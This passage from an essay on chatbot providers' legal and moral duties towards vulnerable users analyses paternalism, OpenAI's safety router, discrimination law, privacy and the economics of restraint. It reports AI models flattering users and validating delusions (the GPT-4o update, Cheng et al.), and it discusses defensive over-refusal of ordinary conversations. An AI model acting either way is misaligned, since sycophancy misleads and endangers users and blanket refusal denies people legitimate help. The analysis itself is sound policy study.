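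Mania is harder to judge from a transcript. *Medical Education* (2004), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, suggests that interference is justified when people act irrationally and out of character, or against their own established goals. A psychiatrist who has treated a patient for years may know that resigning to write a novel is out of character for them, but a provider usually won't know this about a user unless it has kept a long record of their conversations.

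The strongest argument for interfering in a suicidal crisis is that most people would agree to it beforehand. Everyone knows they could become depressed, so everyone might accept a short intervention to find out whether depression is behind their wish to die. Soft paternalism would then respect a wish that turned out to be settled and informed, perhaps that of someone with a terminal illness who had thought about it for a year. A provider can't reliably tell that person from someone who has thought about it for an hour. It can refuse to help either of them die without restraining them, and it has good reason to ask both whether they are safe.

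Dependence provides the weakest case for interference. Arneson discusses young adults who choose to smoke, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. For a soft paternalist, their later regret doesn't make the choice less voluntary. A user who prefers an assistant's company to her friends' may be in the same position. Interference is easier to justify if she has said she wants to see more of her friends, because it then serves her own aim.

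Feinberg's allowance for temporary intervention suits AI providers well, because they seldom know whether a user's choice is voluntary. They can ask a question, withhold a dangerous detail or suggest returning to the subject after some sleep. A longer restriction requires a judgement about the user's mind that a provider isn't qualified to make, because nobody there has examined the user. Even the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI often disagreed about what the model should have written.

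Laws on psychiatric detention offer a rough benchmark for how long a provider may severely restrict a user's service. California allows police officers and certain professionals to detain someone for up to 72 hours for assessment if a mental disorder makes them a danger to themselves or others. Longer detention requires further legal steps. A company that has seen only a transcript has little justification for keeping a severe restriction in place beyond 72 hours without new evidence. A manic episode can last for weeks, but a provider can use gentler measures for that long, such as switching the user to a more cautious model that still helps with everything else.

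*Medical Education* also points out that temporary detention may increase a patient's liberty in the end. That is true if the patient gets treatment and recovers, but it is a poor argument for suspending an account, because suspension provides no treatment.

Arneson rejects Feinberg's soft paternalism and defends hard paternalism in some cases. He argues that an absolute right against interference is implausible because the good at stake can be enormous while the interference is slight. Asking a question before a possible suicide is an example, though a soft paternalist would allow that too. The two views differ over imposing a long restriction on someone who has thought the matter through, but on either view the provider's ignorance is a reason against imposing one.

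### Why the responsibility might fall on the provider

Someone who may justifiably interfere doesn't necessarily have a duty to. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbot companies do bear responsibility, based on a comparison of chatbots with novels and video games. They think all three involve make-believe, in which people can have strong feelings about a character they know isn't real. The results can be tragic, as when suicides among young men reportedly rose after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774.

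Voinea and colleagues hold people morally responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and taken steps to prevent. A novelist can't watch people read and can do little once the book is printed. A game developer can look for harmful patterns among its players and release an update. A chatbot company can monitor a single conversation as it happens and change how the model replies. The company has less control over the text than a novelist does, because the user helps to write it, but it can do much more once something goes wrong.

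Voinea and colleagues say the companies also blur the line between fiction and life. A novel has chapters and an ending, but a chatbot is always available, in a window that looks like a text conversation with a friend. If it tells a user that it missed them yesterday, it uses the conventions of real friendship to bring them back.

The argument from monitoring and control is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with fiction, which doesn't fit a man who sincerely believes he has made a great discovery. The argument also weakens the charge of paternalism. If a company's model has spent weeks flattering a user into a false belief, stopping the flattery is closer to ceasing to harm him than to protecting him from himself.

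Voinea and colleagues give less guidance on what the company must do. They suggest measures ranging from reminding users that the character is fictional to withdrawing a chatbot that keeps causing grave harm. Their reasoning also has an awkward consequence for privacy, since a company that monitored users less would foresee less harm and might claim to owe them less.

Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) bases a duty on loyalty instead. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, so the law requires them to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Erickson argues that companies should owe similar duties when they design a chatbot to act like a trusted adviser. The chatbot would disclose conflicts of interest, keep confidences except in extraordinary circumstances, and not prolong conversations when doing so would harm a user's mental health. It would refuse to help with self-harm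 and adjust its behaviour to a user in distress, but could still answer an adult's question about vaping, perhaps with a warning.

A duty of loyalty would limit a company's power to restrict users as well as its power to exploit them. The company couldn't keep a manic user talking to improve its engagement figures. Arguably it also couldn't cut off a grieving user just to avoid a lawsuit, since that would put its own interests ahead of the user's.

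But a fiduciary has to know what the client's interests are. Erickson would consider how severe, likely and immediate a harm is and whether it falls on other people, and leaves the rest to judgement in context. Those factors don't settle what loyalty requires towards a user who wants most of all to keep talking to a chatbot she believes is conscious. A doctor might look to the goals she had before she became ill, but a provider would know those goals only if she had told it.

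### The dispute over rerouting in 2025

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced the routing described earlier, for conversations showing acute distress. Two weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company wanted to treat adult users like adults. Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that on 27 September users discovered ChatGPT was silently sending some messages to an undocumented model.

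Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), Turley said that the router switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The trigger he described, "sensitive and emotional topics", was much broader than acute distress.

Users objected that the switches were secret and too easily triggered. The Decoder reported that harmless emotional messages and questions about the model's own personality often triggered them. Paying subscribers complained of losing the model they had chosen, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. A petition, *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT*, asked for notice of every switch and a way for adults to opt out.

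OpenAI granted part of this. By mid-October, its help page said that a "Used GPT-5" note would sometimes appear under a rerouted reply. OpenAI also warned there that a model can be wrong about which model it is, so Turley's advice to ask the model was unreliable. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth* (Diana, 2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the phone app didn't show this information and the desktop version hid it behind a tiny icon.

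OpenAI did not provide an opt-out. In October, Altman promised erotica for verified adults, again in the name of treating adults like adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). The router dominated the discussion when OpenAI staff took questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit in November. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments, including complaints that the router had reacted to venting about work and to fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons. OpenAI replied that it had a lot of feedback to work on. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

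Yiwen Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, which users adopted to defend GPT-4o. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 21% opposed routing, safety mechanisms or other changes to the model's behaviour, and 20% asked for more control over which model they used. The most common demand, in 46%, was for OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an earlier analysis of 1,482 posts, found that some paying customers described the loss of GPT-4o as a violation of their right to choose their tools.

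These posts are good evidence of what the protesters wanted, but not of what most users wanted. They came from 6,270 accounts, which posted about ten times each on average, and users who liked the switch had little reason to join in. A language model sorted the posts, and Yiwen Wu has so far checked only part of that sorting against a human reader's.

The protesters were right to object to the secrecy and largely right to object to the trigger. A soft paternalist could defend moving someone in acute distress to a safer model. But sadness about a break-up doesn't mean a person can't choose for themselves, so a rule based on emotional topics restricts many people whose choices are voluntary. An unrestricted opt-out is harder to defend, because most of the harmful conversations that Moore and colleagues studied were with GPT-4o, and a user in a delusional spiral would probably be among the first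 to opt out of the safer model.

### Equal access

People also use ChatGPT to write job applications, study and understand official letters. If signs of mental illness lead to restrictions, people with psychiatric diagnoses will lose more of this help than others, often when they have done nothing dangerous.

In the Reddit session, neurodivergent users and people under stress said they used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and manage daily life, and that blocked content and overcautious replies had made this harder. One asked, "Why is your company discriminating against mentally ill & neurodivergent users?" Yiwen Wu found that 13% of posts with a specific demand objected to stigma, including the portrayal of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional.

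These complaints describe a real drawback, but they don't show what people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts generally want, because the protesters did not have to say whether they had experienced either. The Koko trial is better evidence because its participants had shown signs of a crisis, and many of them just wanted to chat. People who have recovered from psychosis might take a different view of the chatbot that agreed with them, and companies should ask them before settling on a policy.

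A provider that wants accurate flags has a statistical reason to treat people with diagnoses differently. In the earlier example, only 12% of the detector's flags were right. Suppose that suicidal planning were twenty times as common, at 3%, among users who had mentioned a particular diagnosis. About 74% of flags on those users would be right, so the same message would justify a much stronger response. The calculation is sound, but acting on it would penalise people for belonging to a group, and they would learn not to mention the diagnosis.

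A detector can also make more mistakes with one group than another. If it wrongly flags 3% of unaffected users in one group and 1% in another, then out of a million such users in each group, 30,000 in the first and 10,000 in the second get an unnecessary response. How unfair that is depends on the response. An unnecessary helpline banner does little harm, so a provider could accept the difference while it improved the software, but it could not fairly close accounts with the same difference in error rates. Missed cases matter too, because a group whose distress the detector often misses gets less help.

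The Americans with Disabilities Act bars businesses open to the public from discriminating against disabled customers. It covers mental illness that substantially limits a person's life, even if the illness comes and goes. It can also cover someone whom a business wrongly regards as ill, unless the supposed condition is both brief and minor, so a user flagged in error might have a claim. A business may impose necessary safety rules, but must base them on actual risks rather than stereotypes. A separate exception lets a business exclude people who pose a direct threat to others, so a provider could not use it to exclude someone who was suicidal but not a danger to others.

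It is unclear whether the Americans with Disabilities Act covers chatbots. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether it applies to businesses that exist only online, and the one that covers California requires a connection with a physical place. California's civil rights law, the Unruh Act, does apply to online businesses. It would probably forbid a policy of excluding people with schizophrenia. However, a claimant must generally prove intentional discrimination unless the provider has also broken the federal Act. A neutral rule about dangerous messages would therefore be much harder to challenge, even if it affected people with schizophrenia more than others.

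Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects people whose mental impairment has a substantial and long-term effect on their daily lives. Long-term usually means at least twelve months, and conditions likely to recur can also qualify. A service provider may not treat such a person unfavourably because of something that arises from their disability, unless the treatment is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Restricting a user for writing about the voices they hear would fall within this rule. Preventing suicide is plainly a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about proportionality. A provider would struggle to defend closing an account if a cautious model would have protected the user equally well.

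The British Act also requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and to consider them in advance. For a chatbot, an adjustment might let a user keep working on coursework while other subjects are restricted. A company can defend itself against a claim of unfavourable treatment by showing that it didn't know, and could not reasonably have known, about the disability. Detecting signs of illness would weaken that defence, so a provider that took on a duty to notice vulnerable users might also owe them more.

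### Privacy and chilled disclosure

A model has to process every message to answer it, so some machine reading is unavoidable, and providers add more. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) states that the company's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. The more serious intrusions come later, if the company stores a classifier's score, keeps the transcript for longer, shows it to an employee or tells a relative.

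To limit the intrusion on privacy, the duty could cover only what the provider already knows, as in the pharmacy case *Happel*. The assistant would respond to what the user has said in the conversation, and nobody would need to read the chat afterwards or keep a record of it.

This answer works well for an acute crisis but less well for delusion and dependence, which may show only over several weeks. *Hooks*, the case about early refills, supports extending the duty to past conversations that the provider already remembers for the user's convenience. A user who turned memory off would give up some protection for privacy, which is a reasonable choice for someone who is well.

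The threat of lawsuits encourages companies to keep more records, because a full record may help prove that they acted responsibly. But such records can harm users. In 2023 GoodRx, a prescription discount service, agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty after the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing users' health information with companies such as Facebook and Google. A database of people who had considered suicide would be even more sensitive. A law could reduce the incentive to keep such records by requiring companies to delete flags after a short period and protecting them from liability for doing so.

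Users may also say less if they think an employee might read their messages. Edwards's study of therapists, described earlier, gives some reason to worry about this, though it is weak evidence even for therapy. Even a small effect could matter. If one in ten of the 1.5 million suicidal users in the earlier example stopped mentioning suicidal thoughts, the provider would overlook 150,000 people a week, as many as its detector misses. A provider could measure the effect by explaining its review policy more prominently to a random group of users, then comparing how often they and other users mentioned distress.

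### Testing the remedies

Several safeguards could make a duty less objectionable, though none of them answers every objection.

| Safeguard | Paternalism | Equal access | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advance consent** | Meets it, if the user chose freely while well | Meets it, if everyone gets the same offer | Meets it for the monitoring the user accepted |
| **Limits set by the user** | Meets it | Meets it | Mostly meets it; time limits need only usage records |
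| **Notice** | Helps, since the user can object or leave | Helps users to prove unfair treatment | Reveals monitoring without reducing it |
| **Appeal** | Helps if the reviewer is quick | Helps users flagged in error | May make it worse, as staff read more |
| **Time limits on restrictions** | Meets much of it for temporary states | Prevents a lasting label | Helps if the flag expires too |

Limits that users set for themselves work best for dependence. A user could cap her evening use, or tell the assistant to stop asking follow-up questions after midnight. Since she can probably remove the cap when she most wants to talk, the provider might let her choose a delay before any change takes effect.

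Telling users when they have been rerouted to another model takes little effort and would have prevented much of the anger in 2025. A plain label that names the model and explains the reason without suggesting a diagnosis also seems safer for paranoid users than silent rerouting, though some may take it badly. If a man believes that someone is secretly tampering with his chatbot, rerouting him without telling him would make him correct, and discovering this could strengthen the rest of his delusion.

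Appeals are harder to design because users can't prove that they aren't delusional. The reviewer should ask whether the messages justified the restriction, not whether the user is ill. Reversing a restriction quickly also carries a risk, as the allegations in the *Doe* case illustrate.

Advance consent comes closest to resolving the conflict between autonomy and protection. Feinberg's view of personal sovereignty lets people bind their future selves, as Arneson explains, so a provider that follows a user's earlier instructions isn't simply overruling them. Many American states let people record how they want doctors to treat them in a future psychiatric crisis. Similarly, while well, someone with bipolar disorder could tell a chatbot to switch to a cautious model and message their sister if they wrote through several nights and began to describe special powers. They could also decide how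 long the chatbot should ignore requests to cancel the arrangement.

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is a limited version of this. A stronger version would require users to make a real choice, not just accept a sentence in the terms of service. Offering it to every new user would avoid singling out people with a diagnosis.

But people who have never been ill have little reason to plan for psychosis. Most of the Tennessee patients whose psychosis involved chatbots were in their first episode. They would probably have left no instructions, so a provider could have used only short interventions that it could justify without their consent.

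## Whether a legal duty solves the problem of unilateral restraint

A company that makes its chatbot less flattering, or limits late-night use, may lose users to a rival that does neither. This is the problem of unilateral restraint. A legal duty might solve it by making every provider pay for carelessness. Similarly, a bar can more easily turn away a drunk customer if the bar next door has to do the same.

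### The game between two providers

Suppose providers A and B each choose between an agreeable assistant that is always available and a more restrained one. The table shows invented figures for their yearly profits, in millions of dollars.

| | B stays agreeable | B restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays agreeable** | A 100, B 100 | A 120, B 70 |
| **A restrains** | A 70, B 120 | A 95, B 95 |

A loses 30 by restraining if B stays agreeable, and 25 if B also restrains. A therefore earns more by staying agreeable whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both restrained, each would lose only 5 compared with both staying agreeable, because neither would lose users to the other.

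On profit alone, neither company wants restraint, even if its rival restrains too. But suppose each would give up $10 million a year to avoid harming its users. Restraint by both is then worth $105 million to each, compared with $100 million if both stay agreeable. A company that restrains alone gets only $80 million, while its agreeable rival still gets $120 million. Both therefore stay agreeable, although each would be better off if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and companies in this position would have good reason to welcome a law that bound them all.

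Liability can change the choice even for a company that cares only about profit. Let p be the probability that a court holds an agreeable provider liable in a given year, D the damages, and L the profit it would lose by restraint. If restraint removes the risk of liability, the provider should restrain when

p × D > L.

Suppose damages are $200 million. If p is 10%, the expected cost of staying agreeable is $20 million. That is less than the $25 million or $30 million a company would lose by restraining, so both companies stay agreeable and treat an occasional judgment as a business expense. If p is 20%, the expected cost is $40 million. Staying agreeable is then worth $60 million against an agreeable rival and $80 million against a restrained one, while restraint is worth $70 million and $95 million, so both companies restrain.

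If expected liability is between 25 and 30, each company does better by matching the other, whether the other restrains or stays agreeable. Liability alone might not get them to restrain, but a common standard could, by assuring each that the other will follow it.

Restraint rarely removes the whole risk, because even a careful provider will miss some users in danger. If q is the probability that a court holds a restrained provider liable, the condition becomes

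(p − q) × D > L.

If restraint reduces the probability of liability only from 20% to 8%, it saves a company 24 on average, and both companies keep their assistants agreeable. If a court judged providers by whether a user died, rather than by the precautions they took, restraint would barely change the probability of liability, so even enormous damages would give companies little reason to be careful.

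### Whether restraint loses users

The game assumes that users prefer the agreeable assistant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports evidence that they do. It also reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

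The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back. They were also about ordinary quarrels, so they can't show what someone with a growing delusion would prefer. But OpenAI has seen a similar pattern in real use.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update after users posted examples of the model praising absurd ideas. OpenAI said that it had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. It released the update even though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that people who tried this version were more likely to return each day.

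The same article describes an October 2025 message to staff in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to raise daily use by 5% by the end of the year. This is good evidence that OpenAI felt the pressure the game describes.

The April episode is also some evidence against the premise, since OpenAI withdrew a version that had done well in its trial. But it did so because the flattery was so crude that it became embarrassing, and a model that flattered users more subtly might have stayed in use.

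Character.AI, the companion app in the *Garcia* case, took a more drastic step in 2025 when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company called its steps "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They weren't purely voluntary, since Fortune (2025) reported that the company faced several lawsuits and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating seven companies over their chatbots' effects on children.

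It is unclear how many users Character.AI lost because of the ban. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that a year after the ban, about 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million American accounts belonged to registered minors. That suggests the ban affected roughly a tenth of accounts. But teenagers may have chatted more than adults, and the number of accounts doesn't show whether they stopped, lied about their age or moved to another app.

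### When restraint might pay

Demand from business customers is the best reason to think that restraint can be profitable. A law firm that buys an assistant to check contracts wants it to find mistakes, and the partner who pays for it isn't the person it flatters. A company selling to such customers may gain from training that also makes its model less likely to endorse a delusion.

Consumers might also come to trust an assistant more if it tells them when they are wrong. Cheng's participants instead trusted the flattering assistant more, although they had little time to discover that its advice was bad. ChatGPT's audience kept growing in 2026, after OpenAI had begun rerouting sensitive conversations and retired GPT-4o, but it might have grown faster without these restraints.

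Insurance could reward caution if insurers charged careful companies less. So far, some insurers seem more inclined to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that excludes all chatbots from a policy has no reason to lower the premium for a company whose chatbot is safer.

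Restraint seems most likely to be profitable for a company that sells mainly to businesses, and least likely for a companion app, whose product is the relationship itself. Dependence is also probably most common among users of companion apps, so a legal duty is most needed there.

### Apps and models that a duty doesn't reach

A duty that covers only some providers can send users to the others. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which calls for a federal duty of care towards minors, argues that even if the largest companies keep their voluntary commitments, teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. The same could happen under a law that covered companion apps but exempted general assistants, or the reverse.

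American laws can cover foreign apps with American users, but a court can't easily collect damages from a company with no assets in the country. Removing the app from app stores is a partial solution. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores while Italy's privacy regulator was investigating it. People could still reach the service through a browser, so removal mostly stops new and casual users.

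Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, are even harder to regulate. Their developers can't see the conversations, so they can't notice that a user is in distress, switch the user to another model or alert a relative. A law could require developers to test for sycophancy before release, but users can retrain the model afterwards. *Lost in Delusion* also found that some open-weight models, such as Llama-3.3-70B, validated delusions far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

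Few people in a crisis are likely to install a language model at home, because it takes some skill and often an expensive computer. Small companies that build companion apps on open-weight models create a more serious gap, since they make the same technology as easy to use as ChatGPT. But they run a service and can see what happens on it, so legislators can impose the same duty on them as on OpenAI.

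### How many users would move

Techdirt argues that displacement has already happened on social media, where conversations about suicide moved to places with less oversight and support after large platforms hid or banned them. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures for how many people moved or what happened to them.

Some unlicensed casinos advertise to British gamblers as "not on GamStop", the national scheme through which people bar themselves from licensed gambling sites. These casinos are plainly seeking customers who have tried to stop. The advertising shows that there is a business in serving gamblers whom licensed sites must refuse, but not how large that business is.

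Norway removed slot machines from public places in July 2007. Ingeborg Lund surveyed the same people before and after, and found that gambling and gambling problems fell, with no clear sign that players had switched to other games. The result is encouraging because it suggests that much harmful use depends on convenience. But it may not carry over to chatbots, because users can switch to another chatbot in a few taps, while players had trouble finding another slot machine after the ban.

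Some displacement wouldn't make a duty pointless. Suppose restraint halves the risk to a vulnerable user, and an unregulated app doubles it. If a share m of vulnerable users move to the unregulated app, the average risk, compared with what it was before, is

0.5 × (1 − m) + 2 × m.

This is below 1 when m is less than one-third. On these invented numbers, the duty would still reduce harm if a quarter of vulnerable users left, but not if 40% did. Mild measures are less likely to drive people away, which is another reason to prefer modulated service to refusal.

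### Breaches that nobody sees

Liability deters a provider only if someone notices the breach and can prove it. This is easier in chatbot cases than in dram-shop cases such as Myers's, because a family can often find the transcript on the user's phone or obtain it in a lawsuit.

Most people harmed by a chatbot won't sue. A man who spent six months and his savings on an imaginary invention may be too embarrassed to sue, or may still believe in it. The less likely a company is to be held liable, the higher the damages must be to deter it. If restraint costs the company $30 million and the chance of liability is 5%, damages would have to exceed $600 million. Courts can sometimes add punitive damages to make up for the cases that never reach them, but California removed the punitive damages provision from SB 1119.

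Sycophancy is especially hard to prove because it is a tendency. One flattering reply may be an accident, so only a test over many conversations can show that a model flatters people too much. The company's own records may be the best evidence. If staff considered a version too flattering, but the company released it after a user test showed that people returned to it more often, a jury could reasonably conclude that the company had put growth first.

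### Different rules in different states

A provider that operates in fifty states can often follow the strictest rule everywhere. If Oregon requires a second intervention and California doesn't, the provider can still give Californians one without breaking any law. This helps with the problem of unilateral restraint, because one state with a strict rule can raise the standard for the whole country.

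A legal duty doesn't solve the problem when one state forbids what another encourages. New York will soon ban the use of a minor's mental health information from earlier sessions, while a state that requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts may expect a company to use that information. The company would have to run different systems in different states and work out where each user is, which OpenAI can afford more easily than a start-up can.

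Different definitions also affect competition, because a companion app covered by New York's Article 47 competes for lonely users with general assistants that may be exempt. If the exempt assistants are just as agreeable, the law puts the covered app in the same position as a provider that restrains itself while its competitors do not.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. In the game, an agreeable provider with a 20% chance of owing $200 million has an expected cost of $40 million. If it owns only $50 million, its expected cost falls to $10 million, which is too little to make it choose restraint. Companies with fewer assets may therefore take greater risks.

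Character.AI was valued at $1 billion in 2023, after raising $150 million from investors. In January 2026, it and Google agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits over harm to teenagers (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October.

The cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy is disputed, and the company itself has given more than one explanation. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and the company's statement that high development costs had caused it to fail. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*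 (2026) cites both high costs and potential liabilities from litigation and dealings with regulators.

Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that Character.ai considered its business unsustainable even without its legal problems. It had also tried to save money by making its product cheaper to run, but that hadn't worked.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that Character.AI went bankrupt because it restrained itself, even though the bankruptcy came less than a year after it banned minors. A company that loses money on its users would have been in trouble with or without the teenagers, and Character.AI did not name the ban in any of its stated explanations. The case also doesn't show that lawsuits alone can destroy a chatbot company.

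Bankruptcy can separate a company's technology from its debts. Normally, someone who buys a whole company also takes on what it owes. In bankruptcy, a buyer can purchase selected assets, and the people with claims against the old company share the proceeds. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that Character.AI wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances".

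*Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) summarises a Wired report that Disney had asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could acquire its technology without its legal problems. The court notice mentions an agreement between the two companies dated 18 September, more than three weeks before the filing. The date fits the report but doesn't prove that Disney made the request.

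On 2 December the company announced its auction results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Both sales need the court's approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

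The two bids total more than $52 million, so creditors won't necessarily go unpaid. But $50 million is only the minimum the company owes. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are normally paid first, and people with injury claims usually share what remains with other unsecured creditors. A family with a large claim might recover a small part of it years later.

The new owner would itself be liable for harm it causes, so the duty would still apply to the platform, but the owner might be unable to pay damages. Hong reports that Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it as the initial bidder, and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the firm's financial backer confidential. If the firm owns little besides the platform, a large judgment could lead to another bankruptcy and sale.

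Regulators can influence such a sale. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected in November, arguing among other things that the platform couldn't be sold without the safeguards that companion chatbot laws require. According to the December announcement, no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to Smirks and Pangs. The objection may well have contributed to that exclusion, although the company didn't say so.

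Hong also reports that the proposed sale included internal risk scores for users Character.AI had flagged. A duty to detect distress would lead more companies to create such scores, and any of those companies might sell its assets to pay its debts. This strengthens the case for making companies delete old flags, and a law could also stop them from selling the flags they keep.

A co-defendant that can pay damages reduces the problem. Google had rehired Character.AI's founders, and Judge Conway allowed most of the claims against Google to proceed alongside those against Character.AI. Families who can sue only a small company have no such protection. Extending liability to more investors and technology partners would help those families, but it might also discourage large companies from helping small ones improve their safety systems.

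### Defensive refusal

A duty could also make providers too cautious. Suppose a conversation earns a provider one cent, and one in ten million conversations that mention suicide leads to a $10 million judgment. The expected liability is $1 per conversation, a hundred times the profit, so the provider would rather refuse them all. Some of those conversations may be worth far more than a dollar to the person having them, but the provider doesn't receive that benefit.

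Techdirt argues that under laws like California's, a company that can't predict which conversations will end in tragedy will push a crisis line at any hint of distress, cut users off, or avoid mental health altogether. It points out that about half of the people who die by suicide denied suicidal intent to their doctors in the preceding weeks.

The danger is real, but Techdirt makes the law sound harsher than it is. SB 243 lets a provider continue a conversation about suicide as long as it maintains its protocol and refers the user to help. The early evidence is also mixed. OpenAI was facing many lawsuits when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, yet the new version named crisis lines less often than the old one. Its replies were also shorter and contained fewer questions, which might be a less obvious form of defensiveness.

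Legislators can reduce defensive refusal by making bad refusals count as breaches of duty too. If a company had to take reasonable care when it ended a conversation, blanket refusal would no longer be the safe choice. A regulator could check compliance by sending test messages in which it poses as bereaved parents and nurses, as well as people in danger. Courts alone are less likely to correct the problem, because someone a chatbot turned away would struggle to prove that the refusal harmed them.

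### Deliberate ignorance

When liability depends on what a provider knew, the provider can lower its risk by monitoring conversations less. It could stop running classifiers, or store conversations only on users' devices, where its staff can't read them. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, and also predicts that companies would make conversations inaccessible unless a classifier flags them, partly to attract users who value privacy.

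The compromise she predicts is sensible, but it shows why companies are hard to punish for ignorance. Encryption can protect users' privacy and also let a company argue that it didn't know a user was in distress, and a court may be unable to tell which purpose the company had. A constructive knowledge rule, or a statute that requires reasonable efforts to detect distress, avoids that question because under either, the company's motive for not looking doesn't matter.

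Neither rule requires staff to read private conversations, since software can score a message, adjust the model's reply and then discard the score.

### Alternatives and additions to liability

Several other rules could support a duty or partly replace it. Each changes a different part of the game.

| Rule | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe harbour** | Lowers q, the careful provider's chance of liability | Companies may do only what the list requires |
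| **Common standard** | Assures each company that its rivals will restrain too | It may be weak or soon out of date |
| **Compulsory insurance** | Stops a small company's limited assets from capping D | Insurers have little data for setting prices |
| **Independent audits** | Raise p by exposing breaches | Companies can change a model after the audit |
| **Limits on engagement-seeking design** | Lower L by banning ways to win users from a careful rival | Flattery is hard to define precisely |

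Miers and Yeh, the critics of early crisis notices whom Techdirt quotes, want a liability shield modelled on Section 230. Before that law, a court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards, which gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Miers and Yeh think chatbot providers similarly need protection from liability for trying to help people in distress.

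The comparison works for companies that would otherwise refuse to discuss suicide. But a shield that protected every provider would lower both p and q, and the agreeable provider in the game would have nothing to fear. A safe harbour that protected only companies meeting certain conditions, as the Texas rule for bars does, would keep the difference between p and q that makes restraint worthwhile. The conditions could include responding well to test users, so that a company couldn't qualify just by showing a banner.

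Competitors could write a common standard themselves, but an agreement between rivals to make their products less appealing might violate antitrust law. Voluntary promises are also easy to abandon. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. A standard set by legislators or a regulator avoids both problems, though it will change more slowly than the models do.

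Compulsory insurance is the most direct way to protect injured users when a company goes bankrupt. If the law had required Character.AI to carry a policy, injured users could have claimed on it whatever happened to the company. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect a chatbot before covering it. But insurers can't yet price the risk well, and a high minimum level of coverage could drive out small companies, including careful ones. A minimum that rose with the number of users would be fairer.

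Audits can find a problem before anyone has to sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require companies to test their chatbots for risks to minors and publish the results. It argues that such a law would probably have led OpenAI to find and fix the weaknesses in ChatGPT for Teens before its launch. But a company that tested only single messages about suicide could pass easily and still miss what happens to a psychotic user after fifty replies. Independent auditors should therefore choose at least some of the tests and repeat them whenever the company makes a major change to its model.

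Limits on design address the competitive pressure directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, to improve "re-engagement and user retention". If the law banned such messages, a careful company would no longer lose users to a rival that sent them. A regulator could enforce the ban by opening a few accounts and waiting to see whether messages arrived, without reading anyone's conversations or deciding who is ill. Limits on sycophancy would be harder to enforce, because a model has to be able to agree with users who are right. A regulator could measure sycophancy by asking each model the same questions twice, once as a user who is right and once as a user who is confidently wrong, and comparing the answers.
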